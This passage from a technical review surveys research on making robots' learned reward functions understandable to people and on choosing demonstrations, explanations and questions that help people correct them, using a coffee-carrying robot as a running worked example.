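Each lesson covers a small set of related facts, such as the upper and lower limits on the penalty for mud. The robot demonstrates these facts and asks the person to predict its path in a new scene. If the prediction is wrong, the robot shows the correct path beside the person's, gives a simpler demonstration aimed at that mistake, and sets another test. If the person fails again, the robot gives only tests and feedback until the person gets one right, then moves on to the next lesson.

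Lee and colleagues recruited 206 people and analysed data from 204, with 68 in each of three groups. One group saw only demonstrations, another also took tests with feedback, and the third used the full system. The median number of demonstrations and tests was the same in every group, so the full system did not just provide more teaching. The researchers then used the robot's reward function to measure the regret of the paths people predicted.

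| Teaching | Average regret, both tasks | Average usability rating on the harder task (out of 5) |
|---|---|---|
| Demonstrations only | 0.42 | 3.21 |
| With tests and feedback | 0.29 | 2.64 |
| Full system | 0.24 | Not significantly different from the others |

The full system reduced regret by 43% compared with demonstrations alone (p = 0.027). Most of the gain came from the harder task, in which a robot must decide whether a skateboard is worth fetching. The group with tests and feedback did not differ significantly from either other group, so the study does not establish how much the extra demonstrations and repeated tests contributed. Several people in that group said they wanted more demonstrations to clear up their confusion, and frustration at not getting this help may explain the low usability rating.

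All these methods assume that people watch a robot and infer its reward function. *Teaching Robot Policies to Humans Using Erroneous Examples* (Narayan, 2025) offers some direct evidence from 39 people who were taught with one of Lee and colleagues' lesson plans. Twenty-five of them had to explain their answers in writing, and 15 of those mostly reasoned about what features were worth, like the participant who wrote of "testing my theory of green's value". Others restated the goal or copied earlier demonstrations. The people who reasoned about features generally predicted the robot's behaviour better, but the groups were small. Being asked for an explanation may also encourage such reasoning.

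Narayan also tried teaching with mistakes. One group saw the robot take a wrong path, chosen to match a common misconception from the earlier study, and had to explain and correct the mistake. This technique has helped pupils in mathematics classes, but here it made no significant difference to people's predictions, either immediately or a day later. Each group started with 12 to 14 people, so the study could have missed a moderate benefit.

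### Showing what a robot has learned so far

The robots in these experiments had fixed objectives, but when a person is still teaching a robot, the behaviour it shows can also guide the next round of teaching. Gu, Croft and Kulić (2024), in *Demonstration Based Explainable AI for Learning from Demonstration Methods*, tested this with 26 university staff and students, who taught a simulated robot to reach one of two goals on a grid. Participants gave five demonstrations at a time, from which the robot inferred a reward function. One group then watched five runs of the robot's current policy, while the other saw no runs until the end. Both groups saw a score for how often the robot could reach a goal.

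The system has no model of the learner. It simulates runs from across the grid, sorts them into successes and failures, and samples from each group in proportion to its size. If the robot fails from two-fifths of the starting positions, two of the five runs it shows are failures. The person sees both what the robot can already do and where it still needs teaching.

Every participant who saw the runs taught the robot to reach a goal from every position. Four of those who did not see the runs never managed this, even after ten rounds. One said of the score, "saw no change, so I gave up", whereas a participant who had watched the runs realised that the robot was "not going to learn from one side". Seeing the runs also helped people predict the robot's behaviour. At the end, those who had seen them correctly predicted, on average, 4.0 out of five next moves and 4.8 out of five destinations, compared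 with 3.3 and 3.9 in the other group.

The study is weaker evidence that people understood the robot's objective. The robot's reward function had a separate value for every cell of the grid, and participants made their predictions on that same grid. They could have succeeded by remembering which areas the robot handled well, without learning any trade-off that would carry over to a new scene. Which runs people see probably matters as well. Gu and colleagues cite an earlier study by Sena and Howard in which seeing runs improved people's teaching only when the runs showed how well the robot generalised. Runs from positions the person had already taught did not help.

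In the study by Gu and colleagues, participants who had seen the runs predicted the robot's behaviour better but did not rate their understanding any higher. The same was true of the full system in the 2024 study by Lee and colleagues. An agent that asks only whether its objective is clear could therefore get the same answer from someone who can predict its behaviour and someone who can't. Asking the person to predict what the agent will do in a new scene is a better check.

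## Stating the objective as weights, rankings or reasons

An agent can also state its objective, so the person does not have to infer it from behaviour. After its first update, the coffee robot's mean weights are 0.63 for clearance and 0.37 for speed. It could report this estimate in several forms.

| Form | What the coffee robot would report |
|---|---|
| Weights | Clearance 0.63, speed 0.37 |
| Ranking | Clearance matters more than speed |
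| Trade-off | An extra 0.1 of clearance is worth a loss of up to 0.17 of speed |
| Breakdown of a decision | The wide route earns 0.57 for clearance and 0.11 for speed; the short route earns 0.06 and 0.33 |

The ranking is the easiest to read, but it is true of any clearance weight above 0.5. With the chair in the way, the robot takes the short route if the weight is below about 0.53, so someone who knows only the ranking cannot be certain which route it will take. The trade-off shows that it will take the wide route, which then offers 0.8 more clearance for 0.9 less speed, because the robot would give up as much as 1.36 of speed for that clearance.

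Weights are easy to misread because they depend on units. If the robot measured clearance in centimetres, with 50 cm counting as a full score of 1, the same objective would have a clearance weight of 0.0126 per centimetre. A person who saw that beside a speed weight of 0.37 might think the laptop hardly mattered.

A single pair of weights also doesn't show how uncertain the robot is. The weight of 0.63 matches none of the robot's three candidates, and the robot still assigns a 10% probability to the speed-first weighting. The robot arm that Merker and colleagues tested reports its uncertainty by naming a feature. Its method assumes that people who attend to a feature keep it fairly constant across demonstrations, so the robot looks for features that vary more in the person's demonstrations than in simulated ones by someone attending to them.

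After reading the sentence, participants overwhelmingly reported emphasising the feature it named, whereas after watching the robot they often picked the wrong one. But when the learning rule gave that feature no extra weight, demonstrations given after the sentence made the learned reward worse by 0.017, much like those given with no guidance. Workload did not differ significantly between conditions. Of the 12 participants, five preferred the sentence, five watching the robot and two no guidance. One of those who preferred watching said it was easier to make the "smallest perturbation to an existing trajectory" than to start afresh.

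### How much of the reward to explain

A robot can list its weights if it has only a few, but a list of thirty may overwhelm the person. In 2021, Sanneman and Shah planned a comparison of six kinds of explanation: the full reward function, a subset of its features, an *abstraction* that merges related features into groups, demonstrations, a summary of the agent's policy, and a breakdown of the reward into its parts. *An Empirical Study of Reward Explanations With Human-Robot Interaction Applications* (Sanneman and Shah, 2022) reports the experiments that followed, which compared a broad range of techniques on rewards with different numbers of features. The experiments measured people's workload and used a set of assessments to test how well they understood each reward.

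People understood rewards less well, and found them more work, when the rewards had more features. Giving people the reward information directly was effective regardless of the number of features, but workload was higher when they got all or nearly all of it. Abstractions supported understanding better than every approach except direct information. For the more complex rewards, they were also associated with lower workload and better ratings from participants. A robot whose reward has many features could therefore show a few groups of features first and let the person expand the one that looks wrong.

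In *Transparent Value Alignment* (2023), Sanneman and Shah use the title phrase for the whole loop of inferring, explaining and correcting. Sanneman's doctoral thesis of the same name (2023) developed the idea and tested four measures of how closely a person's reward function matches an agent's. A statistical analysis of people's scores found two underlying components. *Feature alignment* is how similar the features and weights are, and *policy alignment* is how similar the resulting behaviour is. The two can differ, as they did for the coffee robot once a chair obstructed the wide route.

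The thesis also varied how many tasks people had to do while receiving an explanation and how many agents shared the work. Direct and complete information again raised workload across the experiments. Abstractions were a promising compromise, but only if they suited the domain and the user. Participants rated scenarios with more agents more favourably, possibly because each agent then had a simpler plan.

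### Simplifying a reward automatically

Those findings leave open who should choose the groups. Sanneman, Tucker and Shah (2024), in *An Information Bottleneck Characterization of the Understanding-Workload Tradeoff in Human-Centered Explainable AI*, generated them with the *information bottleneck*, a method that looks for the groups Z that maximise

I(Y; Z) − λ × I(X; Z)

X is the original item, such as an object on the table, and Y is its reward. The first term is the number of bits the groups preserve about the reward. The second, which the researchers call *complexity*, is the number of bits the groups preserve about which item it was. A larger λ produces fewer, coarser groups. The researchers judged each grouping by its *distortion*, the mean squared error in predicting each item's reward from its group.

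Suppose the coffee robot has learned a separate penalty for passing close to each of four equally common objects: 0.9 for a laptop, 0.8 for a tablet, 0.3 for a book and 0.2 for a mug. These are some of the possible groupings.

| Groups | Complexity | Distortion |
|---|---|---|
| All four objects together | 0 bits | 0.0925 |
| Laptop and tablet; book and mug | 1 bit | 0.0025 |
| Laptop and mug; tablet and book | 1 bit | 0.0925 |
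| Each object separately | 2 bits | 0 |

Using one bit to separate electronics from everything else removes nearly all the error. The other pairing also uses one bit, but it is no better than a single average because both of its groups have a mean penalty of 0.55.

Sanneman and colleagues tested such groupings online. In one experiment, 51 people planned a path across a five-by-five grid of rewards. In one version of the grid, the rewards fell off smoothly with distance from the best square, and in the other they were random. In a second experiment, 47 people planned paths to collect coloured samples whose reward depended on how blue they were, either smoothly or in steps. Participants saw the rewards as a heat map with one to eight regions. Some maps grouped items by reward, and others deliberately grouped them by something less relevant, such as the column of the grid or the amount of red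 in a colour.

After each map, participants ranked items by reward and drew the best path they could. To score the path, the researchers divided its regret by the difference in reward between the best and worst possible paths, then subtracted the result from one. This is stricter than dividing by the best reward alone. If the coffee robot's weighting is balanced and only the two original routes exist, someone who wrongly picks the short one scores 0 by this measure and 0.83 by the earlier one.

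The table gives the correlations (Spearman's ρ) after the researchers excluded incomplete and inattentive responses, which left 45 people in each experiment.

| Task | Ranking score and distortion | Path score and distortion | Workload and complexity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random grid | −0.83 | −0.68 | 0.53 |
| Smooth grid | −0.97 | −0.63 | 0.23 (not significant) |
| Colours, smooth reward | −0.47 | Not significant | 0.24 (not significant) |
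| Colours, stepped reward | −0.40 | Not significant | 0.18 (not significant) |

When the researchers pooled each person's two answers and allowed for differences between people, workload rose significantly with complexity in both experiments. In the grid tasks, each extra bit added about 34 points to a baseline of 80. The link between distortion and understanding is partly a result of the design, since some maps were misleading on purpose. It is good evidence that badly chosen groups mislead people, but weaker evidence about how to choose between two sensible groupings. Participants also had only to understand the reward, not to correct it. (In their scouting game, Yuan and colleagues compared brief and full explanations with people who were correcting the machine.)

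### Screens, augmented reality and touch

In the grid tasks, the heat map covered the same squares that participants had to cross, but in the colour tasks it covered a palette, and participants had to carry the information over to a separate grid. Sanneman and colleagues suggest that this extra step may partly explain why path scores in the colour tasks did not track distortion.

*Augmented reality*, which overlays graphics on a person's view of the real scene, could avoid such a step. The coffee robot might shade the table around the laptop, darker where it expects a larger penalty. A second colour could mark places where its candidate weightings lead to different routes. The person would see a distance on the table instead of a clearance weight of 0.63, without needing to know the units. A screen could show the same shading on a camera image, but the person would have to look away from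 the arm.

A *haptic* display communicates through touch, which suits a person whose hands are already on the robot. The handle of the arm could vibrate more strongly as the robot became less sure of the route, so the person would know where guidance was most useful without looking up. But a vibration could hardly convey two weights and a trade-off, so it would work better as a prompt to look at something more detailed.

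Habibian and colleagues found that researchers who explained what a robot had learned often ignored the physical display, while those who built displays seldom designed them for a robot that was learning. Their review describes a trend from purely visual feedback to immersive and non-visual signals, and towards combining signals so that each conveys a different aspect of what the robot has learned. In its case study, people guided a robot arm by hand while interfaces showed its learning in real time. The results supported the view that this feedback improves the interaction for both the person and the robot, but because the displays were tested together, the effect of each one is unknown.

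### Checking the reasons behind a reward

An agent can assign the right reward to every familiar situation for the wrong reason. If the laptop has always been on the left of the table, the coffee robot may have learned to avoid the left side instead of the laptop. Its routes will look right until somebody moves the laptop.

*Explanation-Guided Reward Alignment* (Mahmud, Saisubramanian and Zilberstein, 2023) gives the example of a self-driving car whose training data show drivers stopping for people with dogs but include no cases of a dog alone. The intended rule is to stop for pedestrians or dogs, but three other rules fit the data equally well: stop for pedestrians; stop only when a pedestrian and a dog are together; and stop for any object, including a plastic bag. More data from the same streets would not distinguish the intended rule from the others, and staging encounters with loose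 dogs could be dangerous.

In the REVEALE framework, the car explains the reward it gives to a situation it has already seen, such as a person walking a dog. The explanation gives the reward and an *attribution*, a score for how much each feature contributed to it. If the dog contributes almost nothing, a tester can see that the car might not stop for a dog that is alone. The tester only has to notice that the reason is wrong, without thinking of that case in advance.

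When the tester rejects an explanation, the agent draws another reward function from those it still considers plausible and explains that one. The tester picks the better explanation, or supplies the correct attribution if they can. The agent then rules out every reward function whose explanations conflict with the answer and chooses the most probable of the rest. It repeats the tests until it passes them all.

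For a linear reward, the simplest attribution is the gradient, which is how much the reward changes when each feature increases slightly. This equals the list of weights, so the coffee robot would give 0.63 for clearance and 0.37 for speed as its reasons for either route. Mahmud and colleagues prove that a single correct attribution from the tester would therefore determine the whole reward, but the tester would have to write down the weights, which people find hard. Choosing between two explanations is much easier. If the pairs are random and the tester never errs, each choice halves the volume of possible weights on average, so seven choices would rule out about 99% of it. In practice, explanations are not random, so more choices may be needed.

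A second type of attribution, the *saliency map*, keeps the size of the gradient but drops its sign. The tester can see that dogs matter but not whether their presence makes stopping better or worse. With d features, even an exact map leaves up to 2^d possible combinations of signs.

Mahmud and colleagues compared both types in five simulated tasks. All the agents first learned from ranked examples of behaviour. Some then learned from choices between explanations, 64 in the tasks with linear rewards and 256 in the other two. The table shows the average reward each agent earned in new environments.

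| Task | Ranked examples only | With signed explanations | With unsigned explanations | Best possible |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Avoid water in new places | −6.33 | 2.00 | 2.00 | 2.00 |
| Stop for pedestrians and dogs | −4.19 | −2.01 | −15.6 | −2.00 |
| Avoid lava, absent from training | −7.72 | −2.50 | −5.50 | −2.50 |
| Choose a safe, comfortable road | −6.20 | −4.41 | −4.51 | −3.58 |
| Collect coins and avoid enemies | 0.00 | 29.11 | 28.57 | 29.34 |

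Signed explanations brought the agent close to the best possible reward in four of the tasks. They also raised the worst result from −24.0 to −4.7 in the road task, where safe roads in the training data tended to have poor mobile reception. Adding more examples could not replace the explanations. Accuracy stopped improving after 128 examples in the linear tasks and 1,024 in the others, because further examples contained no new kinds of situation.

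In the pedestrian task, feedback on partial explanations, which omitted the sign, left the agent far worse off than no explanations at all. The missing sign did little harm in the water and coin tasks, where the agent was confused only about which feature mattered.

These results come from simulations in which the feedback was always accurate. A real tester might tire before the sixty-fourth comparison, or prefer an explanation that merely sounds sensible. The method also assumes that the agent's features can express the intended reward. If the car had no feature for dogs, its explanations could not refer to them.

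### When the person and the agent mean different things

A person who reads "distance from the laptop: 0.63" will correct the number according to what they think the feature measures. In Merker and colleagues' simulated task, the feature is the horizontal distance between the robot's hand and the laptop. Someone who thinks of distance in three dimensions might push the arm upwards to protect the laptop. The robot would register no change in this distance, but an increase in another feature, height above the table. It could then learn to carry the cup higher everywhere, even though the person only wanted more room around the laptop.

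*Aligning Human and Robot Representations* (Bobu, Peng and colleagues, 2024) describes this as a general problem. A person judges a task through their own *representation*, meaning the aspects of the scene they attend to and how they combine them. Their demonstrations and corrections depend on that representation, but the robot interprets them through its own. If the two representations differ, the robot can learn the wrong reward even when the person makes no mistakes.

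Suppose the coffee robot can take two routes that keep equally far from the laptop. One scores 0.3 on speed and the other 0.4, but the faster one passes over a phone. The person wants to protect all electronics, so they prefer the slower route. The robot has no feature for the phone, so the routes differ only in speed according to its features. Raising the clearance weight adds the same amount to both routes' scores, and the robot keeps choosing the faster one. The person could reverse the choice only by making the speed weight negative, which would make the robot favor slower routes in general.

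The robot could still detect that something is wrong. Under each of its three weightings, the noisily rational model gives the slower route a probability below one half, so the probability of the person choosing it ten times in a row would be below one in a thousand. Since no weighting would explain those choices well, the robot should suspect a missing feature instead of settling on the least bad weights.

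Bobu and colleagues measure how well a robot's features φ_R match a person's features φ_H with

ψ = −min_F Σ ‖Fφ_R − φ_H‖² − λ × (number of robot features)

The matrix F combines the robot's features into the closest possible copy of the person's, and the sum covers the situations they might face. The first term is therefore low when the robot lacks something the person cares about. The second term penalises extra features, which could lead the robot to learn accidental patterns such as "avoid the left side". F is linear because a robot that needed a complicated conversion would need many more examples from the person. The measure is mainly a way to state the goal, because nobody can observe a person's features directly.

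Bobu and colleagues think it is unrealistic for a designer to list every relevant feature in advance. A robot could instead work from raw camera images, which may contain everything the person sees, but it would need large amounts of varied data to learn what matters. After reviewing more than 100 papers, they concluded that a better-structured representation improves alignment but always takes more human effort. That effort may go into collecting data, building and extending a list of features, or designing training tasks that indirectly reveal what people notice.

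The most direct remedy is to teach the robot the missing feature. The person labels situations with how strongly the feature is present, and the robot fits a function to the labels. For the phone, the person might rate twenty positions of the cup by how much they endanger electronics. The robot could then use that rating as a feature alongside clearance and speed, and learn a weight for it from further corrections. But a complicated feature could take many labels to teach, especially if it has to work in every room.

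Language models can reduce this effort by supplying common-sense features, as FLEX did when it extended a rule about laptops to all electronics. They can also remove irrelevant features. Merker and colleagues added an apple, a bowl, a fork and a marker to their simulated table as distractors, then asked GPT-5.2 which features a typical person would consider necessary for the task. With this filter, the robot did not ask about the distractors, and its questions still improved the learned reward at least as much as random ones. But a filter based on a typical person may discard a feature that matters to a particular user. Merker and colleagues suggest that a future robot could name the features it is unsure of and ask whether they matter before requesting any demonstrations. Some systems use a language model to write the whole estimate as sentences that the user can edit.

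Even when a person and an agent use the same name for a feature, they should check that they mean the same thing by it. The coffee robot could shade the table according to its own "distance from the laptop" score, then lift the cup to show that height does not change the score. A person who expected the score to rise would then know to correct the definition rather than the weight.

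## Choosing questions that inform the agent and reveal its beliefs

An agent that waits for corrections learns only from the mistakes that people happen to notice. In *active learning*, the agent chooses what to ask about. The coffee robot might show two routes and ask which one the person prefers. People will answer only a limited number of questions, so the robot should choose routes that make each answer informative. It should also consider that the person may infer from a question what the robot has and has not learned.

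### Measuring what a question is worth

In *Active Preference-Based Learning of Reward Functions*, Sadigh, Dragan and colleagues (2017) had the agent construct the two motions that the person would compare. The agent looked for the pair for which the person's answer would remove the most volume from the space of possible reward weights. In simulated driving, it found the desired reward faster than methods that did not choose or construct their own questions.

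Bıyık, Palan and colleagues (2019) showed in *Asking Easy Questions* that two identical motions get the highest possible score on this measure. The robot cannot predict which one the person will pick, so the question seems to address a lot of uncertainty, but the answer carries no information. The method still works in practice because the search usually settles on another pair, but it often produces questions that people cannot answer. For example, a robot that knows only that its speed should be between 0 and 10 metres per second might ask someone to choose between 4.9 and 5.1.

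Bıyık and colleagues instead choose the question with the highest *information gain*, which is the expected fall in the robot's uncertainty about the weights:

I(w; q | Q) = H(w) − E[H(w | q, Q)]

Q is the question, q is the person's answer and w is the set of weights. H is *entropy*, −Σ p log₂ p, which measures uncertainty in bits. A fair coin toss has an entropy of one bit. E is the average over the possible answers, weighted by the probability the robot assigns to each.

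The coffee robot starts with three equally likely candidate weightings, so its uncertainty is log₂ 3, or 1.585 bits. It asks the person to choose between the short route and the wide one, and assumes a β of 5. If the person picks the wide route, 1.338 bits remain. If they pick the short one, 1.151 bits remain. The robot gives the wide route a probability of 0.57, so it expects to have 1.258 bits left. The expected information gain is therefore about 0.33 bits.

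The same quantity has a second form, which explains why it favours questions that people find easy:

I(w; q | Q) = H(q | Q) − E[H(q | w, Q)]

The first term is the robot's uncertainty about the answer. The second is the person's uncertainty when answering, averaged over the weights they might have. A good question has an answer that the robot cannot predict but the person can give with confidence.

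| Question | Robot's uncertainty (bits) | Person's uncertainty (bits) | Information gain (bits) | Volume-removal score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Short route or wide route | 0.984 | 0.657 | 0.327 | 0.489 |
| Two routes, one with 0.1 more clearance and the other with 0.1 more speed | 1.000 | 0.989 | 0.011 | 0.500 |
| Two identical routes | 1.000 | 1.000 | 0 | 0.500 |

The volume-removal score, which is one minus the sum of the squared probabilities of the answers, ranks the two useless questions above the useful one. Information gain ranks the question about the short and wide routes first, by a factor of 30. The robot can learn more by changing the scene and asking about the same two routes with a chair in the way of the wide one. The gain then rises to 0.42 bits because the speed-first and clearance-first weightings assign higher probabilities to opposite answers.

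Bıyık and colleagues compared the two measures with 15 people in two simulations and 12 people who watched a real robot. Each participant answered 15 questions chosen by each measure, in random order and without knowing which measure had produced each one. Participants found the information-gain questions easier in all three settings (p < 0.005). In the two simulations, they also compared the final behaviours and preferred the one learned through information gain (p < 0.05). In separate tests with simulated users, an "About Equal" option consistently reduced wrong answers.

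The calculation depends on the model of how people choose. If β is too high, the robot will overestimate how well people can tell similar routes apart and will ask about routes that are too similar for them to compare reliably. To decide when the robot should stop asking, Bıyık and colleagues assign each question a penalty, such as the time it takes to answer, and prove that the robot should stop once every remaining question's penalty exceeds the information it is expected to provide. With a penalty of 0.05 bits per question, the coffee robot would ask about the short and wide routes but not about the pair that differs by 0.1. This rule depends only on what the robot has left to learn, so the robot may stop while the person still doesn't know what it has learned.

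### How an informative question can mislead

*Here's What I've Learned* (Habibian, Jonnavittula and Losey, 2021) describes a robot putting away dishes. It has learned where to stack them but is unsure how high to carry them. Its most informative question compares a low path that ends at the stack with a path that stays high and so never stacks the dishes. The question is meant to resolve only the height, but a person who sees the robot put dishes in the wrong place will probably conclude that it hasn't learned where to stack them either, and may waste effort teaching it again.

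At the opposite extreme, a question can reveal the robot's beliefs without informing the robot. For example, the robot could show two paths that both stack the dishes and both go up and down. The person would see that the robot understands stacking and is unsure about height. But if the two paths have the same average height, the robot learns nothing from the person's answer.

To find questions that do both jobs, Habibian and colleagues model how a person interprets them. They summarise what the robot has learned as z, which holds two numbers for each feature. One is the feature's average over the behaviours the robot might choose if it had to act now, and the other is its standard deviation. For the dishes, z might be an average of 0 and a deviation of 0 for distance from the stack, and an average of 0.5 and a deviation of 0.3 for height. They then assume that the person expects a question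 to resemble what the robot has learned:

P(Q | z) ∝ exp(−‖(μ_Q, σ_Q) − z‖²)

μ_Q and σ_Q are the averages and standard deviations of the features across the options in the question. Suppose one option stacks the dishes at a height of 0.1, and the other leaves them a distance of 1 from the stack at a height of 0.9. For distance and height, the averages are 0.5 and 0.5, and the standard deviations are 0.5 and 0.4. The squared distance from z is 0.51, so the question scores exp(−0.51), or about 0.60. If both options instead stack the dishes, at heights of 0.2 and 0.8, the question matches z exactly and scores 1. The heights in this second question differ slightly less, but it avoids giving a false impression about stacking.

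The robot chooses the question that maximises

I(w; q | Q) + λ × b_H(z*)

where z* is what the robot has really learned and b_H(z*) is the probability that the person would give to it after seeing the question. A larger λ puts more emphasis on revealing. If the person's answers are consistent, each one tells the robot less than the last, so the first term shrinks towards zero. Habibian and colleagues prove that the questions therefore become purely revealing over time.

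In an online survey, 50 people watched a robot arm ask revealing questions and rated how well it understood three preferences. On average, they correctly distinguished the preferences it had learned from those it had not. In simulation, the robot learned as quickly with the combined method as with purely informative questions, and the person stayed as well informed as with purely revealing ones. Simulated people learned no more about the robot's learning from informative questions than from random ones. But they interpreted questions exactly as the model assumes, so the simulation cannot show how well real people would do.

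Two studies, each with 10 people and a real robot arm, provide better evidence. In the first, participants answered eight questions from each robot on each of three tasks. They found the combined robot's questions easier to answer, more revealing and better focused on specific parts of the task (p < 0.01 for each). Their ratings of its final behaviour did not differ significantly from their ratings of the informative robot's (p = 0.233).

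The second study tested whether participants could use what the questions revealed. In a sorting task, the researchers secretly prevented the robot from learning which cup to pick up. After 12 informative questions, participants were unsure whether the robot had learned any of the three preferences. After 12 combined questions, they recognised that it had learned the shelf and the position on the shelf but not the cup. In a stacking task, participants could stop teaching and deploy the robot whenever they thought it was ready. The robot had typically learned enough after two to four questions. Participants deployed it after about six combined questions, but when it asked informative questions, they answered all 12 and never deployed it because they did not know it had learned the task.

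A revealing question can also expose a mistake that the person has no way to correct. If the robot has wrongly become certain that the dishes belong on the left, both options will put them there. The person will notice, but choosing either option gives the robot no evidence about which side is correct. The person needs another way to respond, such as rejecting both options or pushing the arm. An agent can also reveal its estimate by always proposing its current best plan, as the scouts in Yuan and colleagues' game do, but that plan may not be the most informative one to ask about.

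Some participants also did not know how to answer when one option got the height right and the other got the stacking right. Habibian and colleagues had expected them to choose based on the feature they cared about more. The researchers now suspect that a question can vary several features when it is meant to reveal the agent's beliefs, but should focus on one when it is meant to gather information.

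### Telling a teacher what the robot already knows

Informing the agent and revealing its beliefs can be separate steps. In *ToM-2 Understanding Statements for Teacher-Guided Preference Learning*, Mirenzi and Admoni (2026) let the person choose the comparisons and have the robot report its knowledge separately. They point out that a robot can expect at most one bit of information from a two-way question, because it does not know the answer in advance. A teacher who knows the answer can pick an example that rules out three-quarters of the remaining candidates, which gives the robot two bits.

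Teachers lose this advantage when they don't know what the robot has already learned. Mirenzi and Admoni give the example of a family teaching a robot to set the table. One person teaches it where the cutlery goes, and another later corrects where it puts the mug. The first person then returns and teaches the mug's position again. To prevent this, the robot estimates what each teacher thinks the robot knows. At the start of a teacher's turn, it shows two table arrangements and marks the one it believes is better. It chooses the pair that would most correct the teacher's idea of what it knows, and considers only pairs that fit its own belief.

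In simulation, a robot that chose its own questions needed about 1.6 rounds per reward weight to reach a fixed accuracy. Teachers who always knew what the robot had learned needed 0.8. Four teachers who took turns without reports needed 1.1, and targeted reports reduced this to 0.95. A plain summary of the robot's average belief helped with 10 weights but not with 20 or more.

Mirenzi and Admoni then asked 101 people to teach a simulated robot where to put a fork, a knife and a cup, alternating turns with a hidden computer teacher. The robot's final estimate was more accurate with targeted reports than with no reports (an effect size of 0.30) or with plain summaries (0.24), but these effects are small and part of the gain came from the computer teacher's turns. Participants' own turns did not reduce regret significantly more with targeted reports than with summaries (0.07). The paper does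 not analyse the trials in which the robot chose its own questions, so only the simulation supports the claim that teachers do better than a robot that asks its own questions.

### Naming the feature that people neglected

Information gain can direct questions well only if the robot's belief reflects what it is really unsure about. If the person neglected the laptop while keeping the cup upright, the robot may become confident that the laptop does not matter. Merker and colleagues designed *Ambiguity-Sensitive Querying* to detect this situation. They give each feature its own rationality parameter, which represents how carefully the person attended to it:

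P(route | w, β) ∝ exp(β₁w₁φ₁(route) + β₂w₂φ₂(route) + …)

If β for the laptop feature is zero, that feature's weight has no effect on what the person does. Every value of the weight then fits the demonstrations equally well, so the robot can't learn it from them. The robot has to work out which features the person neglected and then ask for help with them.

1. **Remove irrelevant features.** The robot applies the language-model filter described earlier, because people have good reason to ignore features that do not affect the task.
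2. **Measure the spread.** The robot calculates how much each remaining feature varies across the person's demonstrations. If five routes have clearance scores of 0.2, 0.9, 0.5, 0.8 and 0.1, the variance is 0.125.
3. **Compare it with a reference.** Some features naturally vary more than others. Merker and colleagues therefore simulate demonstrators who attend to every possible combination of features, and record the variance of each feature when the demonstrator attends to it and when they do not.
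4. **Infer what the person neglected.** Suppose a variance of 0.125 is nine times as likely from someone who ignores clearance as from someone who attends to it. If the two were equally likely beforehand, there is now a 90% chance that the person neglected clearance. The robot does this calculation for every set of features and picks the most probable set.
5. **Name the feature.** The robot tells the person that it is uncertain how to handle the distance to the laptop, and asks for demonstrations that focus on it.
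6. **Weight the demonstrations.** In the new demonstrations, the robot assigns a high β to the named feature and a low β to the rest. In the original demonstrations, it does the reverse.

Because of the last step, someone who concentrates on the laptop can let the cup tilt a little without teaching the robot that tilting is acceptable. The fourth step limits the method to short lists of features, since each added feature doubles the number of sets. Four features give 16 sets, and 30 give more than a billion.

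In the 12-person study described earlier, demonstrations improved the learned reward when they followed an explanation, but not when they followed a displayed run or no guidance. Merker and colleagues had used the special weighting only for the demonstrations that followed an explanation. When they applied it in all three conditions, the differences were no longer significant (p ≥ 0.183), although results were still slightly better with the explanation. This suggests that most of the measured benefit came from how the robot interpreted the demonstrations rather than from people giving better ones. The robot would still need the explanation to justify the weighting. With so few participants, the study also cannot rule out a modest improvement in the demonstrations.

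After the explanation, people let the features that the robot had not named vary more in their demonstrations, but their average distance from the named object hardly changed. On a scale where higher means further away, the average for the laptop was 0.378 without guidance and 0.380 with the explanation. Merker and colleagues noticed that people had understood the request in two ways. Some kept the arm as far from the laptop as they could, while others tried to show a safe working distance and ended up closer to the laptop than before. People learned from the explanation which feature the robot was unsure about, but not what it currently believed about that feature. The researchers suggest adding a picture of the intended behaviour.

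### Asking for a choice instead of another demonstration

Requesting a new demonstration also means asking someone to repeat work they have already struggled with. A follow-up paper, *Asking Smarter Questions* (Merker, Walker and Bobu, 2026), uses the same diagnosis to choose comparison questions. The robot keeps what it learned from the demonstrations about the features the person attended to, discards what it learned about the neglected features, and assumes that irrelevant features have weights near zero. Most of its uncertainty is then about the neglected features, so the usual information-gain formula selects questions about them. Before each question, the robot can also name those features and ask the person to focus on them.

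In simulation, the corrected belief improved the learned reward over standard active learning by an average of 13.0% after five questions and 11.3% after ten. A study with 12 people tested the corrected belief and the explanation separately and together. Each significantly improved the learned reward after ten questions (p < 0.001), and each helped more when the other was present (p = 0.002). The explanation also reduced workload and made the questions easier to answer. As in the study of demonstrations, the robot always had the correct diagnosis, so these results do not show what happens when it names the wrong feature.

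The method reduces physical effort. Participants rated the physical demand of answering questions at 3.8, while people who had guided the arm by hand in the earlier study rated theirs at 31.7. Overall workload did not differ significantly, at 17.4 for answering questions and 24.2 for guiding the arm.

Directing people's attention to one feature causes a problem over a longer series of questions. In simulations where the person had neglected one feature, performance with explanations peaked after a few questions and then declined. The simulated person judged the options on that feature alone, so the answers gave no information about how to balance it against the others. The coffee robot would have this problem from the start. All its candidate weightings favour more clearance, so a person who ignores speed will nearly always choose the wide route. The answer then provides only 0.07 bits, compared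 with 0.33 when the person weighs both features.

Some participants felt the same limitation. One wasn't "sure how much to prioritize" the named feature over the others, and another preferred to balance them without help. Real people may not ignore the other features as completely as the simulated ones did, which could be why the explanation still helped after ten questions. Merker and colleagues propose that the robot begin with the neglected feature and widen the request as it learns, but they have not yet tested when it should widen the request or whether the changing instructions would confuse people.

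## Teaching as a shared game between human and agent

The agents described so far choose demonstrations or questions using a fixed model of how the person will respond. But people adapt to the agents they teach. Someone who finds that a robot learns slowly may exaggerate a movement, and a robot that expects this should allow for the exaggeration when it interprets the movement. One way to account for this adaptation is to treat the person and the agent as partners in a game and work out what each should do, given what the other will do.

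### The players and the hidden objective

The standard version of this game is *cooperative inverse reinforcement learning* (CIRL), also called an assistance game. In *Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues started from two objections to ordinary reward inference. First, a robot that adopted a person's reward function would learn to want coffee for itself in the morning, rather than wanting the person to have it. Second, reward inference assumes that the person is doing the task as efficiently as possible. This rules out ordinary teaching, such as showing a learner where the spare coffee is or what to do if the pot stays on the heat too long.

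The game has eight elements.

| Element | Symbol | In the coffee example |
|---|---|---|
| World states | S | Positions of the arm, cup, laptop and chair |
| Person's actions | A^H | Pushing the arm, demonstrating a route, doing nothing |
| Robot's actions | A^R | Movements of the arm |
| Transition rule | T | How the scene changes after both have acted |
| Reward parameters | Θ | The three candidate weightings |
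| Reward function | R | Clearance and speed, weighted by the person's true weighting θ |
| Starting distribution | P₀ | The usual scene, with a probability of one third for each weighting |
| Discount factor | γ | How much less a reward counts for each step of delay |

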